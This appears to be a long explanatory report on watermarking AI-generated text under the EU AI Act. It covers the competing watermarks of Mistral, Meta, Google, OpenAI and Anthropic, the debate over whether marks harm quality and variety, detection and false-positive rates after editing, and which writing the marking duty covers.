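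Mistral presented its watermark, Keyrings, on the day the grace period ended. The French company tested it under the conditions in which it serves models to customers, including the methods it uses to speed them up, so the work is clearly meant for practical use. In Mistral's own comparison, Keyrings outperformed the watermarks of Google, OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI had reported in October that its watermark matched or outperformed the others it tested, including SynthID-Text. The two companies used different tests, so it is hard for an authority to tell from their announcements whose watermark is the state of the art.

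Meta's researchers have published two text watermarks, TextSeal and TextSeal2. Mistral ran TextSeal's official detector in its own experiments, so the software is available outside Meta. Testing text from Meta's chatbot would still require Meta's key, assuming the chatbot uses the watermark at all.

Meta also has a reason to be interested in watermarking that is unrelated to informing readers. A company that watermarks its text may be able to show that a competitor trained a model on it. Training one model on the output of another is called distillation, and the full title of the first paper, which Sander and colleagues cite in their later work, refers to "distillation protection" as well as evidence of origin.

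Meta signed the marking Code, although in 2025 it had refused to sign the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models. OpenAI did sign that separate code, and says it was the first American company to do so. The marking Code was evidently easier for Meta to accept, perhaps because its researchers already had a method for marking content.

Microsoft offers Copilot under its own name, so it is responsible for marking Copilot's text, whichever company made the underlying model. It also sells access to other companies' models through its cloud. Products built there may or may not produce watermarked text, depending on the model and its settings.

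xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, will have to justify its own marking method to the authorities, since it has not signed the Code. In 2025 it signed only the safety chapter of the code for general-purpose models. The marking Code did not offer providers a similar choice.

The European Commission invited signatories to join two task forces planned for the autumn of 2026. One aim of the task forces is to advance the state of the art, so the companies that signed may help to shape the standard that authorities apply to xAI, which did not sign.

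### Open-weight models

ChatGPT and Claude run on computers controlled by their providers or cloud partners. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model using software of their own choice. The usual text watermarks are part of the software that selects each word, not of the downloaded parameters. Ordinary software doesn't add a watermark, so a user who doesn't want one has nothing to remove.

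The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems from many of its rules, but not from its transparency duties (Article 2(12)). The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, warns its contributors in *EU AI Act and copyright* that Article 50 is the provision most relevant to them. The foundation describes providers as those who build and distribute AI systems.

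How much a developer has to do therefore depends on whether it offers a system or only a model:

| Who | Duty to mark output under Article 50(2) |
|---|---|
| A company that only publishes a model's parameters | No, although it may sign the Code |
| The same company, if it also offers a chatbot based on the model in the EU | Yes, for the chatbot |
| A developer who distributes a complete open-source chat program | Yes, as provider of the program |
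| A business that builds a product on a downloaded model and sells it in the EU | Yes, for its product |

The Code adds no duty for makers who publish only a model, since the drafters dropped that idea in March.

A business that builds on a downloaded model can hardly argue that it has no way to mark text. Mistral tested Keyrings on one of its own models and on two versions of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, so whoever runs a model can evidently add a watermark without its maker's help. A small company need not invent a method either, because Google has released SynthID-Text as open-source software and OpenAI plans to do the same with its watermark.

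A provider needs to keep its watermarking key secret and provide a detector, which is a heavier burden for a firm of five people than for Google. If a thousand firms did this independently, each would have its own key, and a journalist with a suspicious text would have little chance of guessing which detector to try.

In principle, a developer could build the watermark into a model's parameters by training the model on marked text until it reproduces the pattern on its own. The output would then carry the watermark whatever software the user ran the model with. But a user could weaken the watermark by training the model further.

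An authority can enforce the duty against a company that offers a service such as a chatbot in the EU. It can ask the chatbot questions, demand access to the detector, and check whether the answers carry a mark. If they don't, it can fine the company or order it to correct the problem, even if the model came from a developer in China that has no duty under Article 50(2).

This does not work for a copy running on someone's own computer. The authority would not normally know that the copy exists, and it could not tell from the text that a mark is missing, because an unmarked article might come from a human, an older model or somebody who reworded marked text. A propaganda group with one capable engineer can therefore avoid the marks, while a student using ChatGPT in a browser in Madrid gets them by default.

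## Does a watermark make text worse?

In blind tests, readers have found watermarked answers as good as unmarked ones. But a fixed watermarking key makes repeated answers to the same question more alike, and providers can reduce this loss of variety but not entirely remove it. The blogger John Gruber objects to watermarks regardless of their measured effect on quality, because he thinks a writing tool should choose its words only for the person it is writing for.

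### Gruber's objection

Gruber's Daring Fireball essay of 16 August 2026 starts from the view that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. Leaping at a chance, for example, is not quite the same as jumping at an opportunity, and he wants a model to find the most precise wording every time. He accepts that a perfect answer would take too long and cost too much, but speed and price matter to him as a user, while a hidden mark does nothing for him. On this view, the mark is a defect even if no reader notices it. In a passage reproduced in Siegler's *You Gotta Fight For Your Write*, Gruber calls it offensive that anything "other than my needs" should shape text generated for him.

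The argument is strongest for private conversations. If somebody asks Claude to explain a medical letter and shows nobody the answer, the mark protects no one from deception but still affects the wording. Siegler's main complaint is that Anthropic alters every answer, including those that never leave Claude. He would be less annoyed by a system that only caught people who publish AI essays as their own. The journalism academic Jeff Jarvis, quoted by 404 Media, complains more broadly that Anthropic "declares words fungible".

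Dan Moren, another technology writer, replied that a language model cannot care about words, and asked why people who do care would let one write for them. Gruber answered in Daring Fireball's *Follow-Up Thoughts on Watermarking Schemes for AI-Generated Text* (2026) that he does not use AI for his own writing, but he reads its answers every day and cares a good deal about their style.

Gruber's essay describes the older kind of watermark, which favours words on a green list. His complaint would be sound against that kind, but Claude's watermark is based on SynthID-Text, which has no such lists and can leave each word's average probability unchanged.

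### "The choice was already random"

Anthropic replies that when several words fit, a random number determines which one the model uses. The watermark only changes where that number comes from, so it doesn't replace a word the model had already chosen. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The game is no different for the players, but someone who knows pi can later recognise the sequence.

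Goedecke's *AI text watermarking is not a big deal* gives a clearer example. If Claude gives "overcast" a probability of 80% and "grey" 20%, users get "grey" a fifth of the time with or without the watermark. The watermark therefore doesn't make Claude settle for "grey" more often than it otherwise would.

The quality of the prose comes from the model's probabilities. The origin of a random number matters only if it changes those probabilities or makes separate draws depend on each other. Gruber acknowledged in his follow-up that models choose at random, but argued that ordinary randomness is there to improve the prose, while keyed randomness serves a different purpose and so probably makes the prose at least slightly worse. This does not follow, because neither kind of random number generator uses information about the reader.

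He also compared good prose to program code, where the exact word matters and where Anthropic admits that the watermark can influence few choices. But that is because the model usually gives nearly all the probability to one continuation in code. If a model favored "leaped" over "jumped" as strongly, the watermark would have almost no effect there either. A model that gives the two words equal probability may well be poor at choosing words, but the watermark did not cause that weakness.

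Two co-chairs of the group that drafted the Code replied differently. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, says that quality suffers only in very short texts, and Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agrees, according to a Euractiv report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026). They concede that a mark can do harm, presumably because a provider would have to influence a few choices very strongly to make the mark detectable. Their reply relies on the Code's exemption for texts under 200 tokens. It gives no reason why longer texts should be safe, although Anthropic's argument does, at least for a single answer.

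The main disagreement is about what happens when someone repeats a prompt. In Anthropic's Monopoly example, the players start from a randomly chosen digit of pi. But Claude's watermark calculates its numbers from the key and the preceding words, so the same words always produce the same numbers. In Monopoly, this would be like players in a later game reaching the same square by the same last few moves and finding the die loaded the same way.

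### Three meanings of "no effect"

In the earlier example from OpenAI's Xiang Li, "warm" and "cold" are equally likely to follow "The weather today is". One key raises the chance of "warm" to 70%, and another lowers it to 30%. A provider normally keeps the same key, so its users always get one of these skewed versions and never the even odds that come from averaging the two.

| Claim | In the example | Does it hold? |
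|---|---|---|
| Averaged over all keys, the probabilities are unchanged | "Warm" has a 50% chance | Yes, if the watermark is distortion-free |
| One user who repeats a question gets the usual mix of answers | "Warm" appears in 7 answers out of 10, or in 3, instead of 5 | No, if the key stays the same |
| Readers cannot tell marked text from unmarked | Both words read naturally | Only experiments can show this |

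The claim about averages has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker one, each token keeps its probability given the text so far. In the stronger one, the same is true of the whole answer. Sander and colleagues write the stronger version as

E_k[P_wm(y | x, k)] = p_LM(y | x)

Here y is the complete answer, x the prompt and k the key. The left side is the answer's probability with the watermark, averaged over keys, and the right side is its probability without the watermark.

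A watermark that meets the weaker standard can still fail the stronger one when the same few words recur within an answer. The software can prevent this by making an ordinary random draw at those points, as SynthID-Text can. Sander and colleagues mostly left this safeguard out of their tests of TextSeal, saying such repeats are rare. But in their later paper on TextSeal2, they write that repeats are common in code and in long chains of reasoning.

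How much a watermark skews a single user's text depends on how varied the work is. The key that favours "warm" after "The weather today is" may favour "cold" after "By noon it was". Over a month of different letters and reports, these shifts roughly cancel out, so the key does not make Claude overuse particular words. When the user asks the same question several times, however, the shifts do not cancel out. Five answers would all contain the same word about 17% of the time with the 70-to-30 key, compared with about 6% without a watermark.

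Every distortion-free watermark removes some of the randomness in a model's answers, because a key that has no influence on the answers leaves nothing to detect. Sander and colleagues prove in the TextSeal2 paper that a detector cannot gain more evidence per token than the entropy the key removes.

In the example, the even choice has an entropy of 0.69 and the 70-to-30 choice has an entropy of 0.61, so each choice supplies at most 0.08 units of evidence. A false positive rate of 1% requires about 4.6 units, the natural logarithm of 100. The detector would therefore need at least 56 such choices. To need fewer, a provider would have to skew the choices more strongly.

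### The loss of variety

Keyvan's *AI text watermarking and quality loss* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's acknowledgement of this effect in the supplement to its 2024 paper on SynthID-Text. Eleven days after his essay, Gruber (2026) found a similar admission, of "some reduction to inter-response diversity". The admission supports his suspicion better than his original argument did.

Keyvan gives the example of a writer who dislikes the end of a sentence and keeps retrying. With a watermark, the writer is more likely to get much the same ending again. The supplement itself describes a related problem in systems that generate many answers and keep the best. If only the "cold" version would satisfy the writer, five unmarked drafts include it 97% of the time. The figure is 83% with a key that favours "warm" and almost 100% with one that favours "cold", an average of about 91%. So the watermark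 lowers the writer's average chance of getting "cold" in five drafts, even though each word's average probability has not changed.

Repetition can also mislead people who check facts by asking a model the same question several times and trusting an answer that recurs. Keyvan points out that watermarked answers are less independent, so agreement among them is weaker evidence. The effect is largest where the model is unsure, which is where such a check would be useful.

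Keyvan cites a small test in which the effect was noticeable. The consultant Natzir Turrado reproduced SynthID-Text on an open model and asked it five times to describe a memorable seaside visit. Four of the five answers began almost identically, with a heart that still sang or danced at the memory. Without the watermark, three answers opened in different ways. The effect should be strongest at the beginning, since every answer starts from the same prompt and the key pushes the first choices in the same direction each time. However, five answers to one prompt under one key are too few to generalize from.

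Mistral measured variety more systematically for its launch of Keyrings in December 2026. It used Self-BLEU, a score that rises when different answers to the same prompt share more short sequences of words, and recorded how far each watermark raised the score above that of unmarked text. It then compared watermarks under the same limit, a rise of at most 3.3 points. Within that limit, Mistral's own method detected 91% to 95% of marked 256-token answers, at a target false positive rate of 0.1%.

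When Keyrings has 64 sets of keys, on average one in 64 pairs of answers shares a set. The result is encouraging, but Mistral was testing its own product against its competitors'. Self-BLEU also measures only shared wording, so two stories with the same plot in different words would count as varied. It does not measure whether a reader would mind the difference.

Meta's researchers used the same measure for TextSeal2. It detected 8 to 22 percentage points more 100-token answers than the original TextSeal at equal variety and a false positive rate of 0.1%. A provider could use this improvement to restore variety instead of detecting more text. Anthropic's explainer does not mention variety between answers and refers only to "the key", so outsiders cannot tell how much variety Claude's users lose.

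The watermark is hardly the main reason chatbots repeat themselves. In the same post, Gruber cites Louis Abraham's analysis of the descriptions that programmers attach to proposed code changes on GitHub. One of the eight styles Abraham identified grew from 1% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026, before Anthropic had announced any watermark. Gruber reasonably concludes that Claude's writing has little variety to lose, but the figures also suggest that a model's stylistic tendencies can make text far more uniform than a modest watermark would.

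### What readers noticed

In the largest and oldest test, Google DeepMind had by 2024 served watermarked answers to part of Gemini's traffic and compared how often users gave marked and unmarked answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. CEPA, a think tank, says the test covered almost 20 million responses. According to Anthropic, the ratings showed no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

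A test of this size can detect small effects even if few people rate the answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that users rated one answer in a hundred, that half of the 200,000 ratings were for marked answers, and that 80% of all ratings were positive. A gap of about 0.35 percentage points between marked and unmarked answers would then have been statistically significant.

But the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only measure whether people were satisfied with the answer they saw. Someone who reads one answer doesn't know that it could have said "overcast" instead of "grey", and can't tell whether the next answer would have been similar. Keyvan found no sign that Google had asked people to judge variety. The test also used Gemini as it was in 2024, so the result applies to Claude only if the two models' watermarks and the ways they use words are similar enough.

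Meta's test of TextSeal was much smaller but yielded more information about each comparison. Sander and colleagues collected 6,000 pairs of answers, one marked and one unmarked, to 2,000 questions in English and 1,000 each in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer was marked. All had native-level command of the language, a postgraduate education and at least two years of experience. They could prefer either answer, or call both equally good or equally bad. The majority decided, and a split vote counted as a tie.

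| Language | Marked answer preferred | Unmarked answer preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 124 | 146 | 1,730 |
| Arabic | 201 | 181 | 618 |
| Chinese | 84 | 74 | 842 |
| Hindi | 91 | 89 | 820 |
| Japanese | 143 | 130 | 727 |
| Total | 643 | 620 | 4,737 |

The unmarked answers came out ahead only in English, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. The researchers also tested whether the two kinds of answer were equivalent, a stricter test than looking for a difference. They treated a net preference of less than five percentage points as too small to matter. The results met that standard overall and in every language except Arabic, which narrowly missed it. The overall net preference lies between 0.6 points in favour of unmarked text and 1.4 points in favour of marked text, with 90% confidence, which is well within the five-point limit.

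This is good evidence that a watermark does not make ordinary answers clumsy, but weaker evidence about the fine distinctions Gruber has in mind. The English questions came from a collection that asks for simple explanations, and the annotators did not judge poems, speeches or short stories. They were probably reading fairly short texts, since the marked answers in a set of 6,000 pairs drawn from the same question collections averaged 150 tokens. They also saw only one marked answer to each question, so the study could not test whether watermarking makes answers less varied.

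### What the benchmarks measured

Sander and colleagues measured the accuracy of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with and without the TextSeal watermark. They used 12 benchmarks covering mathematics, code, general knowledge and common sense. At the lower of two temperature settings, the average score was 70.6% in both cases. At the higher one, it was 69.1% with the watermark and 69.3% without.

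The code results were slightly worse. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, the score fell from 97.0% to 93.3% at the lower temperature and from 98.2% to 94.5% at the higher one, a drop of six problems each time. Where only the marked version failed, it was because the model had left out a line that imports a standard component, not because of the algorithm. Sander and colleagues regard the differences as noise, because scores on some of the benchmarks varied by similar amounts when they changed the random seeds and the keys.

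Random variation between keys still matters to a customer whose provider uses only one. Many short programs begin the same way, so a fixed key could repeatedly favour leaving out the import line, while another key might favour including it. This is like the "warm" and "cold" example, except that leaving out the line breaks the program. This is only a possible explanation, but a provider could check a key for such biases before committing to it.

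With OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, watermarked runs used about 16% more reasoning tokens before answering, 240 on average instead of 207. Sander and colleagues attribute this to random variation. That may be right, but the number rose in all five languages, by 28% in Arabic and Hindi. Extra reasoning takes computing time even if the final answer is just as good, so somebody should repeat this measurement with several keys.

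OpenAI tested its own watermark on Astra, one of its most advanced models. 樊 reports that several established benchmarks showed no practically significant loss. Mistral found no significant difference in the quality of the answers it served or on agentic benchmarks, which test whether a model can carry out tasks in several steps. Both companies were testing watermarks they want to use. Such benchmarks mostly reward correct answers and completed tasks, so they would not detect slightly worse phrasing in a watermarked letter of condolence, for example.

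### Which form of the objection survives

Little evidence supports the claim that a distortion-free watermark makes each answer worse. Gruber asked for examples proving that the text was unharmed, but no number of examples could prove that. Large blind comparisons are a better test, and their results so far count against his view. A study in which professional writers judged watermarked fiction or speeches could still find harm, though there is no strong reason to expect it.

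The objection that watermarking reduces variety still holds. Anthropic's statement that watermarking "does not impact the quality" of Claude's output is too broad, because variety matters to anyone who asks for several drafts or compares answers to see whether the model is sure. For most users the harm is probably small, and Mistral's results suggest that a provider can reduce it further. A provider that wants its customers to believe the harm is small could publish how much more alike its answers are with the watermark.

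No experiment could refute Gruber's principle, because even a watermark that improved the prose would serve somebody other than the reader. But we accept such features in other products. A car's exhaust filter does nothing for the driver, and the law requires it for the sake of everyone else on the street. Gruber's case is stronger when there is nobody else to benefit, as in a private chat, and when the user cannot inspect the watermark. He says he would object to a secret mark even if it did no harm to quality, and that a useful mark would be one "that anyone can check".

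## How reliable are the marks in practice?

In OpenAI's own tests, its detector recognised about 95% of marked psychology passages of roughly 300 words, but only 17% after somebody had replaced a quarter of the words. Text watermarks therefore work fairly well when people paste the text unchanged, but poorly when they rework it. Critics conclude that the duty misses people determined to deceive, catches careless users, and imposes burdens that outweigh its benefits. Its defenders reply that much artificial content spreads unedited, and that the AI Act requires only what is technically feasible. There is hardly any public evidence so far that the marks have changed what platforms or readers do.

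### The argument from ineffectiveness

While OpenAI was still holding back its watermark, Willison (2024), a software developer who blogs about language models, argued that watermarking might make sense if ChatGPT were the only chatbot, but that a determined cheat could use another company's model. He quoted a survey from April 2023 in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users told OpenAI they would use ChatGPT less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. He concluded that watermarking was both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage.

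The commercial half of this argument is weaker now that ChatGPT's main competitors have the same duty in the EU, but the other half still holds, because a deceiver can run an open-weight model that adds no mark or rework a chatbot's marked text. *Anthropic's AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that removal tools appeared within days of Anthropic's announcement.

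*How AI Text Watermarks Work and Where Major Providers Stand* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that strong watermarking is impossible under natural assumptions. Watermarking is strong if an attacker cannot remove the mark without noticeably spoiling the text.

People with nothing to hide make no effort to remove the mark, so AI use is easier to detect in an honest translator's work than in a careful deceiver's.

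### What the companies measured

The test results that OpenAI published with its plan of 5 October 2026 are based on a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo gives detection rates for psychology of about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. For mathematics, where word choice is less free, OpenAI describes the rates only as "substantially lower".

OpenAI also tested how replacing words with synonyms affects detection in 400-token passages. The detection rate fell from about 92% to 66% with 10% of the words replaced, and to 17% with 25% replaced.

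Anthropic has published no detection rates for Claude. Claude's watermark is a version of Google's SynthID-Text, so results for that system are the nearest substitute. *On Google's SynthID-Text LLM Watermarking System* (Omidi, Dong and Wang, 2026) cites a detection rate of 85% from Google's original tests, which used 1,500 marked and 10,000 unmarked texts. The tests used Gemma-7B, a small and old model by 2026 standards. Larger models tend to be more certain of the next word, so Claude's text could be harder to recognise, unless Anthropic has a better detector.

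| Watermark and texts | Tokens | Target false positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, psychology | 200 | 1% | About 80% |
| OpenAI, psychology | 400 | 1% | About 95% |
| OpenAI, editing test, no words replaced | 400 | 1% | About 92% |
| OpenAI, editing test, 10% replaced | 400 | 1% | About 66% |
| OpenAI, editing test, 25% replaced | 400 | 1% | 17% |
| Google, simple explanations | 400 | 1% | 85% |
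| Mistral, unedited answers | 256 | 0.1% | 91% to 95% |

The two companies tested different models on different texts, so their results are hard to compare. The freedom of word choice in a text can affect detection as much as the watermark does. Mistral appears to be well ahead, with shorter passages and a false positive target ten times as strict, but it also limited how much a watermark could reduce variety, and a different limit would have produced different rates. Mistral ranked the methods under the same conditions, though it chose those conditions itself. An authority that wanted a ranking would have to run every provider's detector on the same kinds of text, with the same edits and the same false positive rate.

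### Why a few edits do so much damage

One new word also spoils the evidence from the unchanged words just after it. In the earlier worked example, a detector catches 94% of marked 400-token passages. If the keyed numbers depend on the previous four tokens, replacing 10% of the tokens at random lowers that rate to about 51%, and replacing 25% lowers it to about 9%. OpenAI's watermark did somewhat better, but its detection rate fell in much the same way.

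The position of the edits matters as well as their number. If somebody rewrites only one paragraph, a quarter of the passage, most of the four-token runs survive and the detection rate in the example is about 73% instead of 9%. Many people edit this way, so scattering synonyms through a text is a fairly severe test compared with ordinary editing, though a mild one compared with a complete rewrite, which Anthropic accepts will remove the mark.

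A longer text can make up for some of the loss. With 10% of the tokens replaced at random, the detector in the example would need about 1,150 tokens to get back to 94%. With 25% replaced, it would need about 7,100, or more than 5,000 words. Light editing that makes a letter test negative may therefore not be enough to do the same for a report.

### Testing 10,000 texts

How far an editor should trust a positive result depends on the share of tested texts that carry the mark, as well as on the detection rate.

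Suppose a publisher tests 10,000 articles of about 300 words. Of these, 1,000 contain ChatGPT text that carried the watermark when it was generated, and the other 9,000 never had it. With a false positive rate of 1%, the detector wrongly flags 90 of those 9,000, regardless of how much the marked articles have been edited.

| Editing of the marked articles | Correct hits | Wrong hits | Share of hits that are correct | Marked articles missed |
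|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (92% detection) | 920 | 90 | 91% | 80 |
| 10% of words replaced (66%) | 660 | 90 | 88% | 340 |
| 25% of words replaced (17%) | 170 | 90 | 65% | 830 |

About one hit in eleven is wrong in the best case, and about one in three in the worst. The share of wrong hits also rises when marked text is rarer. If only 100 of the 10,000 articles carried the mark and nobody had edited them, the detector would produce 92 correct hits and 99 wrong ones, so just over half of its hits would be wrong.

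A stricter threshold makes hits much more reliable. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag only nine of the 9,000 unmarked articles. It would miss more of the marked ones, but if it still caught 81%, as in the worked example, about 99% of its hits would be correct. Anyone who intends to act on individual hits should therefore prefer the stricter threshold, even though it lowers the detection rate.

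The score also indicates how likely a text is to be marked. In the worked example, unmarked passages of 400 tokens score 400 on average, marked ones average 480, and the detector reports a mark above roughly 447. If one article in ten carries the mark, an article that scores 450 is still more likely to be unmarked than marked, while one that scores 480 is over 99% likely to be marked. Yet both count as hits, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a watermark. Google's software for developers is slightly more helpful because it can also return "uncertain", according to Hamamoto. The March draft's rule on indicating confidence would have helped with borderline scores.

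### What a hit and a miss prove

A correct detection shows that a provider's model generated or processed at least part of the text, but not how much of it. Mistral's detector may flag an entire document because one part is AI-generated, according to the company's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*.

A hit also does not show that the text is false. A marked article may be accurate, and Abu-Fadel notes that OpenAI's watermark cannot verify whether it is. UNU's *Provenance, Not Proof* finds Anthropic's marking policy narrower than the press coverage suggested, which seems right. The watermark gives some information about where words came from, but readers need other evidence to decide whether to believe them.

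Failing to detect a watermark proves even less, because the text may be too short or too heavily edited, or may come from a model that doesn't add one.

In the publisher's example, an article has a 10% chance of carrying ChatGPT's mark before the test. If nobody has edited the marked articles, a test that finds no mark usefully lowers that chance to 0.9%. If people have replaced a quarter of the words, the same result lowers it only to 8.5%, so the publisher learns almost nothing from the test.

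The publisher probably wants to know whether any AI wrote the article. Suppose that another 1,000 of the 10,000 articles came from models without OpenAI's mark. The chance that an article is AI-written is then 20% before the test and still about 12% if the detector finds no mark, even if nobody has edited the articles. No result from one provider's detector can therefore prove that a human wrote a text.

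### Pictures and documents

Signed metadata rarely causes a false alarm, but a screenshot can remove it. In its June statement, OpenAI said that uploading, downloading or resizing a file, or changing its format, can also remove the metadata, and Anthropic adds re-saving to the list.

Most of these are ordinary things to do with a picture, and the person doing them may not be trying to hide anything. Someone who screenshots a generated image to send to a friend removes the credential without knowing it existed.

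The main case for layered marks is that one may survive when another is lost. OpenAI points out that a picture may still carry its watermark after losing its credential. Text copied out of a PDF also loses the credential but keeps its watermark. Mistral combines the two layers whenever it can, but leaves some categories of output unmarked for legal or technical reasons.

Text pasted from a chat window has no second mark, so nothing improves on the detection rates for edited text given above.

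### A separate key for every provider

Because each provider has its own key, a journalist who doesn't know which model might have written a text has to try several detectors, which raises the chance of a false alarm. If five detectors each have a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, about 4.9% of texts with none of the marks will set off at least one of them. Among 9,000 such articles, about 441 would be wrongly flagged, compared with 90 for a single detector. To keep the combined rate at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.2%, and would then miss more marked text.

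A shared detector, one of the solutions the Code permits, would save the journalist time. But if it tested for five marks, it would still have to account for the chance of error in each test.

### Would ordinary AI detectors do better?

Some commercial detectors look for the style of AI writing and need no watermark, key or help from the provider. They can be used on text from any model, including open-weight ones. If they were reliable enough, the case for watermarking text would be much weaker.

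Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors and one open-source model on human writing and the output of several AI models, across different lengths and topics. The best, Pangram, produced almost no false positives or false negatives. Its performance largely held up on passages of under 50 words, which are far too short for most watermarks, and on text run through software designed to make it seem human. It was the only one of the four to keep false positives to 0.5% or less without losing much of its ability to detect AI text.

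These results seriously challenge the duty, and they are a better argument against it than the failures of watermarks alone. They also conflict with Hamamoto's view that these detectors get weaker as models improve, at least for the models available in 2025. But Jabarian and Imas found the near-zero error rates on their own set of texts, and a detector trained on the output of past models may do worse on a new model or an unfamiliar kind of human writing. The other detectors were also less reliable on short and disguised text, so the choice of detector matters.

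A watermark has an advantage over style-based detection because its false positive rate comes from the mathematics of the key, not from a guess about how people write. The provider can calculate the rate in advance, and it should stay the same when its next model has a different style. A detected watermark also points to one provider, which can help trace a campaign. The two methods can complement each other, although the Code makes style-based detection optional.

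### The case for an imperfect mark

Brookings, a US think tank, considers it realistic to make watermarks harder to evade, so that people can identify most AI content from popular models, but it expects them to be of limited use in high-stakes settings. Hamamoto similarly argues that watermarks make casual copying harder and let platforms filter content at scale. He cites *Mark My Words*, a study by Piet and colleagues, which points out that a student who wants to avoid homework is unlikely to put much effort into disguising the AI's output.

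On this view, the mark is meant to catch careless people. This is reasonable if they cause much of the harm, as they may with spam, fake reviews and cheaply made websites full of generated articles. The mark offers little protection against an election fake made by a capable intelligence service, but recital 133 of the AI Act refers to manipulation and deception, which may lead people to expect protection against skilled actors as well as careless ones.

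The reply is most convincing for mass content, because a platform can combine the results for many texts. Suppose it tests 20 posts of about 300 words from every account and looks more closely at any account with three or more hits. With a false positive rate of 1%, an account that never posts marked text would reach three hits only about once in a thousand cases. An account that posts marked text with a quarter of the words replaced would reach three hits about 69% of the time, even though the detector recognises only 17% of its posts. If the marked text were unedited, the account would reach three hits almost every time.

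The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent and that the posts are long, but many social media posts are much shorter. The method would also flag a charity that translates all its announcements with ChatGPT, so a platform would still need a person to check what the account was doing. The platform would also need a detector, and Anthropic's examples of eligible organisations include regulators, the media and fact-checkers, but not social media platforms.

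The law allows for these weaknesses by requiring marks to be robust only as far as is technically feasible. As Hamamoto observes, it doesn't require them to resist a determined attacker perfectly. This answers the complaint that the EU demands the impossible, but not the complaint that the duty achieves too little, because even the best feasible mark may not be worth requiring.

Whether marking is worth requiring depends partly on its drawbacks. According to Hamamoto, SynthID-Text made Gemini's answers only about 0.57% slower. More serious harm arises when an employer or a university treats a detector's positive result as proof of misconduct. Hamamoto advises companies never to base a hiring, academic or legal decision on a detector alone, and the error rates above support this advice.

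### Have the marks changed anything yet?

The clearest reactions so far have come from people who write with AI. Some cancelled their Claude subscriptions, and US searches for watermark removers rose 60% in a week in August, according to Stanciuc. These reactions are evidence that users noticed the announcement, but not that anyone was better informed about what they were reading.

There is no good public evidence that any platform filters or labels text because of a provider's watermark, or that watermarks have made readers more careful. This is unsurprising, since Anthropic and OpenAI currently restrict access to their text detectors. Most readers cannot check for a watermark themselves, so it can affect them only if someone with access to a detector acts on it or tells them about it.

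Mistral went further on 2 December, when it switched on marking in its assistant, Vibe, and opened a public page where anyone can test content for its watermark and metadata. Marking stays off by default in its API and its developer platform, Studio. The page is a useful test case because OpenAI cited the risk of missed marks and false positives to justify its own restrictions. If Mistral published how many people use the page and how often the results are wrong, other providers would have some evidence on whether the public can be trusted with a text detector.

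## Does the duty cover more writing than its purpose needs?

Article 50(2) is meant to protect people from deception, but it also covers much writing that deceives nobody, such as a chatbot's holiday plan or letter to a landlord. Still, it covers less than many critics assume, since the European Commission reads the law as exempting grammar correction, translation and program code. The law therefore does not require some of the marks that users object to most.

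### Private notes, business text and code

According to the European Commission, the duty does not target content that meets two conditions. The content must be unrelated to deception or trust in information, and it must also be something people cannot perceive or are not supposed to interpret or act on. A holiday plan meets the first condition but not the second, because somebody reads it, so the duty still covers it.

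Providers must mark AI-generated content even when it is for private use. A student who has a chatbot write homework need not label it, because deployers' duties do not apply to purely personal activity, but the chatbot's provider must still mark the text. The Commission applies the same reasoning to a deepfake on a family Christmas card.

For chatbot text of more than a few sentences, the Guidelines lead to roughly these results:

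| Text | Must the provider mark it? | Must the user label it? |
|---|---|---|
| A student's homework | Yes | No |
| A letter or work email | Yes | No |
| A consultant's advice to a client | Yes | No |
| A fantasy novel | Yes | No |
| A news summary that only the user sees | Yes | No |
| An unreviewed news article about a town council | Yes | Yes |
| Source code, including comments | No | No |
| Messages that only machines process | No | No |

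A provider could exempt the harmless texts in this table only if it knew what users would do with them. A user can ask for a restaurant review "for my own notes" and then post it under ten names. The provider of a public chatbot therefore can't easily mark published text reliably without also marking private drafts.

Internal company documents are exempt only if they are strictly technical, restricted to a limited group of professionals, and kept inside the organisation by safeguards. The European Commission excludes public and consumer-facing systems from this exemption, so a confidential memo written with an ordinary chatbot does not qualify.

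Under the Guidelines, the duty does not cover source code or comments that form an integral part of it, so programmers have little reason to blame the law for watermarks in their code. Anthropic says its watermark can still appear in comments, where Claude has more freedom in its choice of words.

### What the editing exemption covers

Article 50(2) exempts AI systems to the extent that they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not "substantially alter the input ...". A third exemption, for criminal investigations authorised by law, hardly concerns ordinary writers.

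The European Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, for example with small changes to grammar, readability and format. An edit no longer counts as standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". Whether a change is substantial under the second exemption depends on the case. If a chatbot can both edit and write, the duty does not apply to text it has only lightly edited.

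In the Commission's examples, spellchecking, minor stylistic polishing and AI translation are exempt. Summaries need a mark, and so does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

These examples don't make clear whether people who write in a second language must mark text that AI has polished. Suppose a chatbot makes a researcher's clumsy English fluent without changing her argument. Under the general definition, this is more than standard editing because the style has changed. But the example of rewriting that needs a mark involves changes to style, structure "and" meaning, and her meaning is the same. If she had written the paper in Portuguese and used the chatbot to translate it, the Guidelines would clearly exempt the result, even though every English word would have come from the chatbot.

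The exemption for translation makes sense if the law is about who supplied the content, but less sense if it is about who chose the words, which is all a text watermark can record.

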